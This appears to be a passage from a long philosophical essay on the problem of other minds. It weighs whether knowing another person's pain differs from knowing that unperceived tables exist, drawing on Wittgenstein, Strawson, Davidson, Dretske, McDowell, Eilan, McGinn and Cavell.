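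A common objection is that nobody can imagine what partly unified consciousness would be like. Cochrane cites Elizabeth Schechter's reply that we can't imagine having two separate streams of consciousness either. Imagining being in a state means taking up a single point of view, and according to the theory there isn't one in these cases. The reply answers the objection but is not a reason to accept the theory.

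In 2015, Peter Langland-Hassan used the twins to question the view, accepted by most philosophers, that people can't be wrong about whose pain they feel. Ben may be wrong about who is bleeding, but if he feels a pain, it seems that he can't be wrong about who is in pain. Langland-Hassan argued that such a mistake is logically possible, and may even be actual, in people joined as the Hogans are. If he is right, Hyslop's contrast is weaker, because the label that Ben would lack for Anna's pains would not be perfectly reliable for his own.

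If Cochrane is right that the twins share some experiences, then Ayer was wrong to think that two people can't have one experience, and Sollberger is right that only contingent facts about our brains keep us from it. Tatiana would still need a reason to think that Krista feels the touch too. She has the usual evidence of Krista's speech and reactions, but she may also have something better. People feel an ache in their left hand without having to infer that it is there. If Tatiana grew up feeling some sensations as Krista's in the same immediate way, she would have something close to what Hyslop said nobody could have. That feeling could mislead her, just as people who have lost a hand sometimes feel pain in it, but sight can also mislead people about trees.

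## Whether the concept of another's pain is the difficulty

Every argument so far has assumed that Ben understands what it would mean for Anna to be in pain. Philosophers disagree about how good his evidence for her pain is, but in the 1950s several of them argued that he faces an earlier difficulty. Every pain Ben has felt was his own, so it is unclear how he could have learned from them what it would mean for there to be a pain he does not feel. If he cannot form that idea, he cannot form the hypothesis that Anna's wince is supposed to support.

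Philosophers call this the conceptual problem of other minds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Avramides links it to conceptual solipsism. An epistemological solipsist thinks he can know only his own mind, while a conceptual solipsist cannot even think about anyone else's.

### Pain that I do not feel

The problem goes back to Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 302, he says that imagining someone else's pain on the model of one's own is "none too easy a thing to do", because I have to imagine a pain I do not feel on the model of one I do feel. Ben can imagine the pain in his hand moving to his arm, or imagine feeling a pain in Anna's hand. But in both cases he imagines a pain that *he* feels, and changing its location does not make it someone else's.

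Ben may reply that he needn't imagine anything so difficult, because he only supposes that Anna has the same thing he has often had. Wittgenstein answers in section 350 that this is like explaining "It's 5 o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as here when it is five o'clock here. The time of day at a place depends, roughly, on where the sun stands in the sky, and nobody has specified what would make it five o'clock on the sun. The word "same" doesn't help, because we would first have to know when to call the two times the same. Similarly, if a stove and I are both in pain, the stove has what I have, but this doesn't explain what it would be for a stove to be in pain.

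The comparison works better for the stove than for Anna, and Wittgenstein seems to have thought so too. He held that we can ascribe sensations only to living human beings and to things that behave like them. We can't see how anyone could get the idea that a stone has feelings, but we have no such difficulty with a wriggling fly. So he denies only that Ben could have come to understand "Anna is in pain" by attending to his own pain and adding the word "same", not that Ben understands it.

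### Whether tables raise the same question

Something similar seems to happen when Ben thinks about a table in an empty kitchen. If he pictures it, he pictures how it would look to someone standing there. Berkeley used a similar point against the idea of unperceived bodies.

Wittgenstein considers the thought that I can show anyone the difference between a broken tooth and an unbroken one, but seem able to show the difference between real and pretended pain only to myself. He asks whether the cases are really so different, since I have a visual sensation of the tooth just as I have a sensation of pain. He imagines a world in which patches on leaves and stones hurt anyone who touches them. People there would talk about pain-patches as we talk about red patches.

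The example shows that pain could have been a guide to public things, as colour is. But a pain-patch would be a feature of a leaf, and the pain Anna feels when she touches it would still be hers. The patch is like the table, and Anna's pain is like her experience of seeing it. The conceptual problem therefore concerns all of other people's experiences, including their experiences of tables, but not the tables themselves.

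According to Gomes (2011), in *Is There a Problem of Other Minds?*, Ben can think of other people's pains only if he can separate a pain's existing from its being present to him. He can do this with a table, which stays put while its look changes as he walks round it. He seems unable to do it with pain, since his pain stops when he stops feeling it. Gomes borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams between "I am in pain", which concerns a particular person, and "there is pain", which, like "it is raining", mentions nobody. If Ben learned from his experience only that there is pain, it would give him no idea of a pain that exists without being present to him.

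### Malcolm on "my own case"

Norman Malcolm used these remarks to argue against the argument from analogy at a symposium in 1958. *Augustine on Reasoning from One's Own Case* (Matthews, 1998) quotes him as promising to expose the argument's "most fundamental error". Malcolm found that error in the premise that had seemed safest, that I know from my own case what it is to think and feel.

Malcolm's objection draws on Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. Suppose Ben gave the word "pain" its meaning by attending to something that only he can observe. If he later used the word for a different feeling without noticing, nothing could show that he had made a mistake. Whatever seemed right to him would be right, and Wittgenstein says this means that we can't talk about "right" here at all. A word that nobody can use wrongly has no meaning, so the meaning of "pain" must involve something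 that other people can observe. Ben therefore can't first learn what pain is and then discover that it goes with wincing.

If this is correct, the argument from analogy serves no purpose, because stating its first premise requires the public concept of pain, and anyone who has that concept already knows when to apply it to others.

Wittgenstein's best-known illustration is a community in which everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might contain different things, or nothing, and the word could still have a use, though not as the name of the thing in the box. He concludes that if we treat a sensation as a private object with a name, the object becomes irrelevant to the word's use.

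The weakest part of the argument is the claim that Ben has no check on himself. He can check against his memory, and he also relies on memory and recognition when he checks his use of public words. If he asks Anna whether he has used "oak" correctly, he has to recognise her answer as a yes. A public check may well be better than a private one, but the argument works only if the private one is worthless.

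### Ayer against Vesey

Ayer and Vesey argued about this in their Open University film of 1972. Ayer agreed that children learn words like "hurt" from adults, who see a child showing signs of pain and say that it must have hurt. The child then connects the word with its feeling. But Ayer thought that a speaker can later detach the word from that situation and use it to refer simply to the feeling. Vesey thought that such words have meaning only for someone who can apply them both to himself and to others, and that neither use comes first.

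Ayer then pointed out that Vesey was not a behaviourist and that Vesey accepted that someone can look and sound depressed without feeling depressed. Vesey therefore still had to justify the step from the look to the feeling, whatever his theory of meaning. Vesey replied that people can ask whether a dog or something from outer space has a mind, and that they answer by comparing it with human beings, so the question does not arise about human beings. Ayer objected that it had arisen, because he had just asked it.

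Vesey also distinguished doubt about one person from doubt about everyone. Anna might wince without pain, but he thought it might be illegitimate to ask whether everyone does. Wittgenstein gives this some support when he attacks the assumption that what sometimes happens might always happen. People sometimes disobey orders, but if nobody ever obeyed one, the concept of an order would lose its purpose.

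That is true of orders but not of pain. If everyone except Ben were a zombie, they would go on saying "pain" as they do now, and the word would be as useful as ever, just as "beetle" would be if the boxes were empty. Ayer therefore has the stronger argument. A theory of how "pain" gets its meaning can explain how Ben understands the doubt without removing it.

Ayer also explained why he thought scepticism about physical objects was a somewhat different problem. He regarded the continued existence of an unobserved lamp as a postulate that people adopt because it makes their experience simpler and more coherent. He also justified ascribing experiences to others as a way of explaining their behaviour, but he was much more inclined to treat whether others have experiences as a matter of fact. He added that he might be confused in making this distinction. The distinction depends on his view of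 physical objects, which he still leaned towards treating as constructions out of experience. Someone who thinks the lamp exists independently of experience will say that both beliefs concern matters of fact.

### Strawson's argument about persons

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson tried in *Individuals* (1959) to show that nobody could have the idea of his own experiences without being ready to apply it to others. Latta, in *Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis*, quotes Strawson's own summary of the argument. Applied to Ben, it goes like this:

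1. Ben can ascribe experiences to himself only if he can ascribe them to others.
2. He can ascribe them to others only if he can identify those others.
3. He could not identify them if they were nothing but subjects of experience, with no bodily features.

Strawson concluded that the concept of a person is basic, and that a person is a single thing with both a weight and a headache, which we can't analyse as a body plus a mind.

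Ayer (1963), in *The Concept of a Person*, explains that if Ben can ascribe pain to himself only because he already knows how to ascribe it to others, then an argument from analogy that begins with his own pain assumes what it sets out to justify. Strawson added that if Ben could not ascribe pain to others, he could discover only that pain occurs when one particular body is scalded and not when other bodies are, including Anna's.

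Ayer notes that G. E. Moore partly anticipated this. Moore thought that if Berkeley were right about the objects of perception, analogy could at most lead Ben to believe in unconscious experiences of his own. He took this as a reason to reject Berkeley's idealism, and thought analogy worked well enough once we accept that bodies exist independently of our perceiving them, but Strawson held that it fails even then.

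The first step does not establish that there are other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Other Minds* records that Strawson called his point "purely logical" in a footnote. According to an MIT handout on the chapter, the point is much weaker than it sounds, because it follows from a general rule that anyone who applies a description to one thing must be prepared to apply it to others. Someone who understands "inhabited" as applied to the Earth must also understand it as applied to Mars, even if Mars is empty. Likewise, Ben may understand what it would mean for Anna to be in pain even if she feels nothing.

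The second step has problems too. Gomes points out that he can think the well-camouflaged ninjas hiding in his garden must be very patient, although he couldn't pick them out by looking. If "identify" only means singling someone out in thought, Ben could perhaps do that with a bodiless mind. Strawson needs a stronger requirement, which Gomes traces to Strawson's principle that a concept has meaning only if experience can show us when it applies. That principle is close to the rule that led Ayer to redefine other people's pains in 1936, and philosophers who reject such rules have no reason to accept Strawson's conclusion.

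Strawson also said that behaviour provides "logically adequate" criteria for ascribing experiences, so Anna's behaviour is more than a symptom that Ben has found to go with pain. If this means that the behaviour guarantees the pain, pretence and zombies become impossible, which is the behaviourism he wanted to avoid. If it means something weaker, a gap remains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crispin Wright defended a weaker version, on which the behaviour makes it reasonable to say that someone is in pain unless we know of evidence against it. Wright admitted this leaves room for scepticism. John McDowell rejected that concession and developed a theory of perceiving what others feel.

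### Pain as part of an explanation

Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor gave an influential reply to Wittgenstein's followers in 1965. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they took their opponents to argue that if Ben can tell from a wince that Anna is in pain, then either wincing is a criterion of pain or he must have found that the two go together. Since he has never observed anyone else's pain, only the first seems possible. Chihara and Fodor replied that we may instead be justified in ascribing pain because such ascriptions belong to a system of explanations that is simple, plausible and good at prediction. Physicists use this kind of reasoning to detect particles they can't observe, without ever comparing a particle's track with the particle.

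They agreed with Wittgenstein's followers that children don't learn about the mind by looking inward. As children learn to talk, they learn many connections between mental states and behaviour, and how to explain what others do by what they think and feel. They may learn this through training, or they may have an innate capacity for it.

On this account Ben has no special trouble understanding the claim that Anna is in pain. The claim means that she is in a state that scalds cause and that leads to wincing, complaining and running cold water. Ben can still meaningfully doubt it, but the account lets him answer that doubt with the same kind of argument Russell used in 1912 for the existence of tables. This reply to the conceptual problem is the most favourable to the view that the two gaps are alike.

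But the reply seems to leave out how pain feels. Gomes asks what part the painfulness of pain plays in a concept that people learn as part of a theory. Someone could master the whole theory without any idea of how a scald feels, and when Ben worries about Anna, he worries about the feeling. Ben could try adding that the cause of Anna's wince feels like the cause of his own. Gomes replies that Ben must already understand what it would be for a feeling to be Anna's before he can think of it as causing anything.

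Gomes's own solution is that Ben feels his pain *in his hand*, as something happening to a person with a body, rather than as a bare "there is pain". He can see that Anna is another such person, so he can think of a pain as the kind of thing that might happen to her. This works best for pains and itches. Beliefs do not seem to occur anywhere in the body, although Gomes suggests that once we can think of others as having sensations, we can go on to think of them as having beliefs. Gomes also notes that this leaves open how Ben knows about Anna's pain, since he may experience his own pain as bound up with his body and still be unable to perceive hers.

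### Nagel on which problem matters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Thomas Nagel's 1986 remark that the "interesting" problem of other minds is the conceptual one of how I can understand attributing mental states to others. Hyslop, who defends the argument from analogy, thinks there is little to this problem. Nagel is right that it comes first, since nobody can have evidence for a claim they don't understand. The two gaps also differ here, because it is harder to explain how we can think about pains we don't feel than about tables we don't see.

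But the problem does not support scepticism. A sceptic who suggests that Anna feels nothing must understand what it would be for her to feel something. If Ben could not form that idea, he could neither believe nor doubt that she was in pain. Whatever explains how he understands the doubt will also explain how he understands the belief. So whether or not the conceptual problem is solved, it does not make Anna's pain less probable than the table's existence.

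### Davidson's three kinds of knowledge

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Three Varieties of Knowledge* (1991) that nobody could have one of the two gaps without the other, or be left with only his own mind. He distinguished knowledge of one's own mind, of other minds and of the physical world, and tried to show that each requires the others. His argument has roughly these steps:

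1. Knowing something requires having beliefs.
2. Having beliefs requires grasping the difference between a true belief and a false one. A sunflower that turns towards a lamp has in a sense made a mistake, but it cannot think that it has, so it has no beliefs.
3. A creature can get the idea of objective truth only by communicating with another. Here Davidson relies on Wittgenstein's argument against private language.
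4. To communicate, two people must know something of each other's minds and recognise that they occupy different positions in a shared world.
5. So anyone who knows anything, even what he himself thinks, has some knowledge of other minds and of the world.

Davidson supports the fourth step with a comparison to surveying. Ludwig (2011) explains in *Triangulation Triangulated* that a surveyor can work out the height of a triangle from the length of its base and the angles at the two ends. Suppose a child says "table" whenever there is one in front of them. The child might be responding to the table, or to something nearer, such as the stimulation of their eyes, which also occurs every time. If a teacher responds to the table too, and each notices the other's response, the table is where their lines of sight meet. Davidson thinks that without a second person, nothing would settle what the child's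 word or thought was about.

If the argument succeeds, scepticism about the world and scepticism about other minds both fail, because each sceptic assumes that we could get along without the knowledge he doubts. The argument also undermines the order of inference that Russell assumed in 1912, from one's own experience to bodies and then to minds. Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, says that for Davidson none of the three kinds of knowledge has priority.

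Davidson nevertheless thought that the three kinds of knowledge differ and that none reduces to another. To interpret Anna, Ben has to treat her as largely rational and decide which beliefs would make the best sense of what she says. A physicist also relies on standards of reasoning, but does not treat particles as rational. So for Davidson, knowledge of minds differs in kind from knowledge of bodies but is no less secure.

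The third step is the weakest. The MIT handout on Davidson grants that *we* may need to observe a creature communicating to discover that it has the idea of truth, but it doesn't follow that a creature could not have the idea without communicating. In another essay, Davidson himself asks why someone could not speak in a way that others could interpret even if nobody ever did. The handout objects that his argument there moves from the evidence we could have about a creature's thoughts to what makes it true that it has them, which again ties the facts about minds to our ways of checking them. The second step is also questionable, because a dog digging for a bone in the wrong place seems to believe something false, although it probably has no idea of falsehood.

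Davidson's argument would also only partly establish that Anna feels pain. It concerns thoughts with a definite content, such as the belief that there is a table in the room. If Ben could not have such thoughts without having understood someone else, he has not always been surrounded by Helton's mindless holograms. But zombies still have beliefs, and they could look at the table, say "table" and notice when Ben got the word wrong. Ben could therefore have learned to think among zombies, and Anna could be one of them.

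## Perceiving minds and perceiving things

The suggestion that Anna might be a zombie assumes that Ben would see the same things if she felt nothing. Most of the philosophers discussed so far accept this and ask how he could then infer her pain from her face. Others hold that he can perceive that Anna is in pain much as he perceives that there is a table between them, so that neither belief rests on an inference.

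### Duddington on babies and prams

Natalie Duddington argued in 1919 that our knowledge of other people's minds is "as direct and immediate as our knowledge of physical things". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by "direct" she meant that there is no veil between the knower and what he knows. She didn't mean that the knowledge is complete or easy to get.

Duddington objected to Mill's argument with the example of a two-year-old who understands "mother is angry" and can tell when it is true. On Mill's account, she thought, the child must already have noticed its own anger, listened to how its voice sounds when it is angry, and compared it with its mother's. She called this ridiculous. Like Reid's case of the infant and the nurse, the example concerns how children acquire the belief in other minds, not what could justify it.

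Her own account starts from knowledge in general. She thought that whatever we know confronts us as something given, and that we see it more clearly by attending to it and comparing it with other things. This is as true of a suffering face as of a table. A six-month-old baby has no idea of its mother's mind as distinct from her body, but it is aware of her as a different sort of thing from the pram she is pushing, without first seeing a body and then concluding that the body is alive.

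Duddington also had an answer to the telepathy argument, decades before Ayer put it forward. Seeing someone else in pain usually makes us suffer too, but she thought introspection lets us distinguish our awareness of the other person's pain from the pain we feel because of it. If so, we can be aware of another person's pain without that pain being ours.

She left it unclear why seeing a living body should count as seeing a mind. *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others' Minds* proposes that it does because actions are themselves mental events. Walking, speaking and looking at someone are part of a person's mental life, so whoever sees Anna reach for a cup sees part of her mental life. Mill had asked how he could know that the "walking and speaking figures" around him had minds. On this view, anyone who sees that they are walking and speaking already knows that they have minds.

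The paper concedes that this won't persuade a sceptic, who will say that Ben sees only movement and that the point in dispute is whether the movement is action in this sense. The explanation also works better for reaching than for wincing, since wincing is a reflex and not something Anna does.

Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, which starts from a careful description of experience, reached similar conclusions. Max Scheler held in 1913 that we are directly acquainted with another person's joy in his laughter and his shame in his blushing. He also distinguished perceiving a feeling from sharing it. When a child is crying, one person sees the face but not the distress, another sees the distress and doesn't care, and a third sees it and is moved.

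Edith Stein accepted in 1917 that we know others' feelings directly, but she called this empathy and held that it differs from perception in how it presents its object. She thought there is always a distance between what we are aware of in another person and what that person is going through. So someone can reject the view that we infer others' feelings and still deny that we know minds in the same way we know tables.

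### Dretske's conditions for seeing that someone is angry

The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave a more exact account in the 1960s and 1970s. He agreed that nobody can see another person's anger, but he distinguished seeing a thing from seeing *that* something is so. A person can see a thing without realizing it, just as he can step on a bug without realizing it. Seeing that something is so involves a belief, but it doesn't require seeing everything the belief is about. For example, we can see that a man is rich without seeing his wealth.

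Eilan sets out Dretske's conditions with an example from Quassim Cassam's book *The Possibility of Knowledge* (2007). At a college meeting, someone tears apart the careful financial plans of the Bursar, the officer in charge of the college's money. The Bursar's face is flushed, his hands twitch and his jaw is set. If Ben is at the meeting, he sees that the Bursar is furious in the same way that he could see that a glowing rod is hot:

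| Condition | The glowing rod | The furious Bursar |
|---|---|---|
| Ben sees the object or person. | He sees the rod. | He sees the Bursar. |
| The belief is true. | The rod is hot. | The Bursar is furious. |
| Things would look different if the belief were false. | In these conditions, the rod would not look like this unless it were hot. | In these conditions, the Bursar would not look like this unless he were furious. |
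| Ben believes what he does because he takes the third condition to hold. | He takes the rod to be hot. | He takes the Bursar to be furious. |

The third condition is the most important, and it concerns the actual circumstances. If a red lamp made every rod in the workshop look as if it glowed, Ben would not see that this one was hot, even if it was. Likewise, he would not see that the Bursar was furious if the Bursar went red in any warm room, or often faked a rage to get his way. Dretske accepted that a look that means anger in one person may not mean it in another. His example was his wife, whose set jaw and "characteristic glint" he could read because he knew her well.

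This may not do away with inference. Ben believes that the Bursar wouldn't look like that unless he were furious, and he relies on this belief when he concludes that the Bursar is furious. Someone who reasoned the same way aloud would be making an inference. Cassam later held that knowledge of another's mind can be both perceptual and inferential. If it can be both, the parallel with the rod still holds, but it no longer supports the claim that Ben perceives the fury rather than inferring it.

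The two cases also differ in how Ben could have learned what the looks mean. He has probably held his hand near glowing things and felt the heat, but he has never felt anyone else's fury. This doesn't matter on Dretske's account, which requires that the third condition be true and that Ben believe it, but not that he has checked it. Someone who thinks knowledge requires good reasons, and not just a reliable connection, will find the difference more important.

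### Can Ben see that the Bursar has a mind?

Dretske thought that Ben can know in this way what the Bursar is feeling, but not that the Bursar has feelings at all. If "has a mind" replaces "is furious" in the third condition, the condition requires that the Bursar would not look like this unless he had a mind. But a zombie Bursar would have the same flushed face and set jaw, so the condition fails.

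The condition holds for fury because if the Bursar weren't furious, he would most likely be calm and look calm. But if he had no mind, he would be a zombie and look just as he does.

Dretske therefore had to accept that Ben knows the Bursar is furious, and knows that only a being with a mind can be furious, yet doesn't know that the Bursar has a mind. Most philosophers accept closure, the principle that if you know something and know what follows from it, you can know that too. Dretske rejected it. In his view, Ben presupposes that other people have minds when he judges what they feel, but he doesn't know it.

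The same is true of tables. Ben can see that the table is brown, because if someone had painted it white it would look white. He can't see that there are any physical objects, because if he were a brain in a vat everything would look the same. On Dretske's account, the two gaps are alike both in what Ben can know and in what he can't. Dretske said he did not believe there was "any particular, any special, problem about other minds".

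Cassam accepted the four conditions but not the conclusion. He argued that for Ben to see that the Bursar is furious, the third condition must hold and Ben must believe that it holds, but he need not *know* that it does. To know this, he would have to rule out zombies, a demand Cassam called the "zombie elimination requirement". Cassam thought that Ben has to meet this requirement only to know *that he knows*. If the Bursar is in fact furious, Ben can see that he is, and this puts Ben in a position to know that the Bursar thinks and feels, without first needing a proof that other minds exist.

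Cassam's position avoids Dretske's odd combination but seems to make it too easy to know that someone isn't a zombie. Ben looks at the Bursar, sees that he is furious and deduces that the Bursar isn't a zombie, but Ben would have gone through the same steps if the Bursar were one. It is just as easy for someone to look at a table, see that it is brown and deduce that he isn't a brain in a vat, and he too would have gone through the same steps if he were one. Dretske and Cassam disagree about what knowledge in general requires, so whichever of them is right about zombies is right about vats too.

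### McDowell's single treatment of both cases

John McDowell denied that Ben has the same evidence when Anna is in pain as when he faces a painless duplicate. He held that when Ben sees a table, the table itself is part of his experience, whereas when he hallucinates one, he only seems to have such an experience. Ben may not be able to tell which is happening, but it doesn't follow that the two experiences have a common core and that this core is all the evidence he ever has.

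McDowell treated Anna's wince in the same way. Either she is expressing pain or she only appears to be. If she is expressing pain, Ben sees her doing something that a painless duplicate could not do, and her pain is not a further fact hidden behind her face. Ben's ability to recognise pain sometimes fails, but McDowell held that these failures don't stop it from giving him knowledge when it works.

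According to *McDowell and reason externalism*, McDowell thought philosophers make similar mistakes in the two cases. When they discuss other minds, they suppose Ben's evidence stops at Anna's skin. When they discuss the world in general, they suppose it stops at his own experiences. In both cases they then need an inference to reach what they have left out.

The parallel is close but not exact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDowell thought that when Ben sees Anna wince, he experiences behaviour that expresses her pain, not the pain itself, whereas he sees the table itself. Ben can be wrong about the table in one way, by hallucinating it, but about the pain in two, since he may be hallucinating Anna or she may be pretending. So a theory meant to do without inferences still puts bodies first and minds second, as Russell did. The additional possible error makes it easier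 to be wrong about pain, but it doesn't make being wrong about it a different kind of failure.

McDowell's account also has the same limit in both cases. It implies that if Anna is expressing pain, Ben can know that she is in pain, but it doesn't give him a way to establish that she is expressing it. So it provides no argument against the zombie story or the brain-in-a-vat story.

### Eilan on "this object" and another "I"

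Eilan calls the view that these philosophers share the "Nothing Special Claim". On this view, we know about other minds through perception and inference, just as we know about the material world, so other minds need no theory of their own. She points out that philosophers can accept the claim while disagreeing about which of the two matters. Dretske relied on perception and Jerry Fodor on inference to the best explanation, and both doubted that other minds posed a special problem.

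Eilan objects to Cassam's step from "he is furious" to "other minds exist". In the thought "I am in pain", "in pain" describes a state and "I" picks out the one who is in it. She argues that to know one isn't alone, one has to know that the "I" has counterparts, which are other points of view from which somebody else can say "I". She compares this with the thought "this object is hot". Ben can think of a rod as "this object" simply because he is looking at it, but staring at Anna, for however long, won't by itself make him aware of another "I".

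Ben can look at Anna and know that she is sad. Eilan accepts this, but thinks that he can do it only because he already has the idea of another point of view, and that this idea must come from somewhere other than perception.

Her comparison is somewhat uneven. Thinking of something as "this" is easy, but Ben's idea of a *physical object* includes its existing when nobody perceives it. Berkeley and Mill both denied that we could get this idea of unperceived existence from perception. If they were right, staring at a rod doesn't give Ben the idea of an independent object, just as staring at Anna doesn't give him the idea of another "I". So Eilan's argument works against philosophers such as McDowell, who think that we simply perceive independent objects, but someone like Mill need not accept the difference she draws.

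Eilan holds that we get both the idea of another "I" and the knowledge that others exist through communication rather than observation, by addressing people and having them address us. Suppose Ben observes that Anna looks sad and thinks "she is sad". He then catches her eye and raises his eyebrows to ask what is wrong, and she looks back at him. Each now thinks of the other as "you".

Eilan takes this idea from *I and Thou* (1923) by the philosopher Martin Buber and adds the strict condition that Ben can think of Anna as "you" only if she is thinking of him in the same way. If she isn't, his attempt fails, just as someone fails to think about "this cup" when there is no cup. If Anna says "I'm sad", Ben learns "You are sad". Since a "you" is someone who can say "I", he also learns that he is not alone. The knowledge is mutual, because he knows of her existence as someone who knows of his.

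Eilan thinks that a simple form of addressing another person begins at about three months, when babies and adults exchange looks and sounds. She distinguishes this from merely passing on information, as when people get answers from Google without addressing anyone. She argues that such exchanges could at most support an inference that someone might be there. For her, to address a person is also to take a moral attitude towards them, so she expects her account to do justice to Reid's complaint about his friends, which she thinks probable inference can't answer.

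A zombie Anna would also meet Ben's eye and tell him that she was sad. On Eilan's account, he would not be thinking of her as "you", but he would believe that he was. Eilan's view therefore has the same form and the same limit as McDowell's. Eilan could add that someone who had only ever met zombies would never have acquired the idea of another "I", so Ben's having it shows that he has met at least one person. But zombies would have looked at him, answered him and comforted him exactly as people do, and Eilan would need to explain why that wouldn't have been enough to give him the idea.

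### Being looked at

*Duddington and Our Awareness of Others' Minds* also holds that perception leaves something out, and finds it in how other people make us feel about ourselves. The paper draws on Jean-Paul Sartre's discussion of the look. Suppose you are reading on a train and notice a stranger watching you with a quizzical expression. The stranger's eyes swerve away when you look up and return when you go back to your book. Unlike a pram, the stranger can make you awkwardly aware of your clothes and skin, and of having an outside that someone else can see.

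The paper compares this with Descartes's argument that he must exist because he is thinking. Someone who reflects on feeling self-conscious finds that the feeling makes no sense unless there are others who could see her as being one way or another. She may be wrong that the stranger on the train was staring at her, since he may have been looking at the map behind her. But the paper argues that she couldn't understand her own mind while doubting that other people exist.

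That seems right as a claim about what she is committed to believing, but it doesn't follow that the belief is true. Fear of ghosts also makes no sense without some belief in ghosts, yet people who fear them don't thereby show that ghosts exist. A person surrounded since birth by Helton's holograms would blush under their gaze. The paper partly accepts this, saying that the argument is meant to remind someone gripped by solipsism of what her own self-consciousness already involves, not to serve as a proof from evidence.

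### McGinn's three problems

Eilan and Duddington's interpreter think that perception leaves out something which other relations with people supply. Colin McGinn thinks that hardly anything supplies it. McGinn, in *Problems of Other Minds*, separates three difficulties:

- The perceptual problem is that human senses pick up very little of what matters. We look at a face from a few feet away and listen to a voice. A dog can smell fear, and some other creature might taste our hormones.
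- The logical problem is that a complete view of someone's body, including every nerve, would still not guarantee that she had any particular feeling.
- The phenomenological problem is that it doesn't even *seem* to us that we see minds, although it does seem to us that we see bodies.

McGinn claims that the external world raises only the logical problem. He says that sharper senses wouldn't help with doubts about it, and that dogs don't know it any better than we do.

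Human senses give us a small selection of the facts about objects, as they do about minds. A dog can smell which of its neighbours walked past an hour ago. An iron rod can be hot enough to burn Ben's hand without glowing. A pit viper, which senses infrared, would detect the heat from a distance when Ben could not. Duddington made the same point about tables, whose atoms we don't see. People needed microscopes and thermometers to find out much of what their senses miss.

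McGinn could reply that these are details, and that better eyes would not make anyone surer that there are tables. But on his own account, better senses could not make anyone sure that there are other minds either, since a creature that tasted every hormone in Anna's blood would still face the logical problem. Tasting hormones also wouldn't settle whether other people see the same colours as we do, which is an example he gives of the perceptual problem. Better senses would tell us more about what objects are like and what people are feeling, but they would not answer a radical doubt about whether there are objects or other minds.

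The remaining perceptual problem is a matter of degree. Ben has good reason to be less sure of Anna's mood than of the table's colour, because most of what he wants to know about the table is on its surface, while much of what he wants to know about Anna isn't.

Duddington and Scheler would deny that there is a phenomenological problem, because they thought that misery and joy are visible in a face. Ordinary experience seems to support them in part, since faces do look sad. But even a few pencil lines can look miserable, though the drawing feels nothing, which suggests that looking sad is just having a certain shape that we respond to. McGinn is probably right that no mind appears to us in the way a body does, but that matters only to someone who wants to base belief in other minds on how things look.

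In *Confined Knowledge*, McGinn draws another contrast between the two cases. Ben knows the shapes of countless things, but he knows with certainty of only one mind, his own. McGinn says nothing else in nature is quite like this. An alien that examined our bodies but was unaware of any mind of its own would take us for elaborate machines.

This contrast assumes that Ben knows the shapes of things. If he is worried that he may be a brain in a vat, he doesn't know the shape of any physical object, and he has one certain example of a mind, his own, but none of a table. McGinn's point therefore shows that minds are harder to know than objects only if we have already set aside doubts about objects, and idealists can use it to argue the opposite.

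McGinn also connects the problem with the question of how bodies give rise to minds. To know Anna's mind as surely as he knows his own, but without introspecting hers, Ben would need a theory that let him deduce her feelings from facts about her body, and that theory would also solve the mind-body problem. McGinn thinks we can never know other minds this surely, and concludes that we can never have the theory. But someone who sees no principled bar to finding the theory can conclude instead that there is no principled bar to knowing Anna's pain for certain. McGinn's main support for his premise is that he finds any alternative hard to imagine.

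### Gomes on what is distinctive

In his 2011 paper, Gomes agrees with Fodor and Dretske that sceptical stories raise no special problem about minds. He also thinks philosophers have often looked for the special problem in the wrong place. Strawson, for example, wondered how "pain" could mean the same thing for Ben and for Anna when Ben learns of his own pain and hers in such different ways. Gomes answers that this is a puzzle only if a word's meaning depends on how we check whether it applies. Ben can tell that a plate is round by looking at it or by running a finger along its rim, without needing two ideas of roundness.

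The problem Gomes does find distinctive is the conceptual one. His solution is that Ben feels pain as something happening to a person with a body, and he draws a wider lesson from it. Philosophers usually ask how Ben knows about an event, Anna's pain, and leave Anna out of the question. Once they separate the pain from the person, it looks like a hidden cause that Ben can only postulate, as physicists postulate particles. Gomes suggests, following Jennifer Hornsby, that this separation is part of what makes our knowledge of other minds look mysterious, and that the problem is really about our relation to other people.

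If Gomes is right, Ben starts from a person with a scalded hand, rather than from a body that behaves in certain ways. This view describes ordinary life better, and it may explain why people don't feel that they are making inferences about their friends. A sceptic will still ask how Ben knows that what is across the table is a person in this sense.

### What each doubt would cost

In *The Claim of Reason* (1979), Stanley Cavell wrote that if material objects turned out not to exist, he would at worst suffer "a generalized trompe l'oeil", an illusion like a painting that passes for a real scene. If there were no other human beings, he thought, his own soul would have tricked him into thinking that it had company. Eilan quotes Cavell's answer and adds that the dreadful thing would be to discover that all the relations we thought we had with others were an illusion.

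The doubts also differ in structure. *Cavell on Outsiders and Others* explains that minds, unlike tables, have an inside and an outside, and that whoever doubts other minds is on both sides. Ben sees Anna from outside, but he knows from inside what it is to have a mind that others see only from outside. His doubt can therefore be active, about whether he can know anyone else, or passive, about whether anyone else can know *him*. Doubt about tables has only the active form, because nobody wonders whether a table can know him.

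Doubt about other minds also persists more in everyday life than doubt about the external world. When Ben leaves his study and puts his cup down on the table, he no longer doubts that the table exists, but he may wonder for years whether he understands Anna, and whether she would tell him if he didn't. People hide their feelings, lie about them and misread one another. Cavell thought that the sceptic about other minds has a real worry of this sort and mistakes it for a lack of knowledge.

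Cavell held that behaviour gives us criteria for pain. These criteria let Ben tell that Anna is showing pain and not embarrassment, but they don't settle whether she really feels it. Cavell asked how Ben responds to her, rather than looking for something further to close the gap, and took up Wittgenstein's remark that "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul."

He called the response acknowledgement. It is something Ben does, whereas knowing is a state he is in. If Ben is certain that Anna's hand hurts but goes on drinking his coffee, he knows that she is in pain but fails to acknowledge it. He could acknowledge it by fetching cold water, or by apologising if he spilled the coffee. There is nothing comparable for Ben to do about the table once he knows that it is there.

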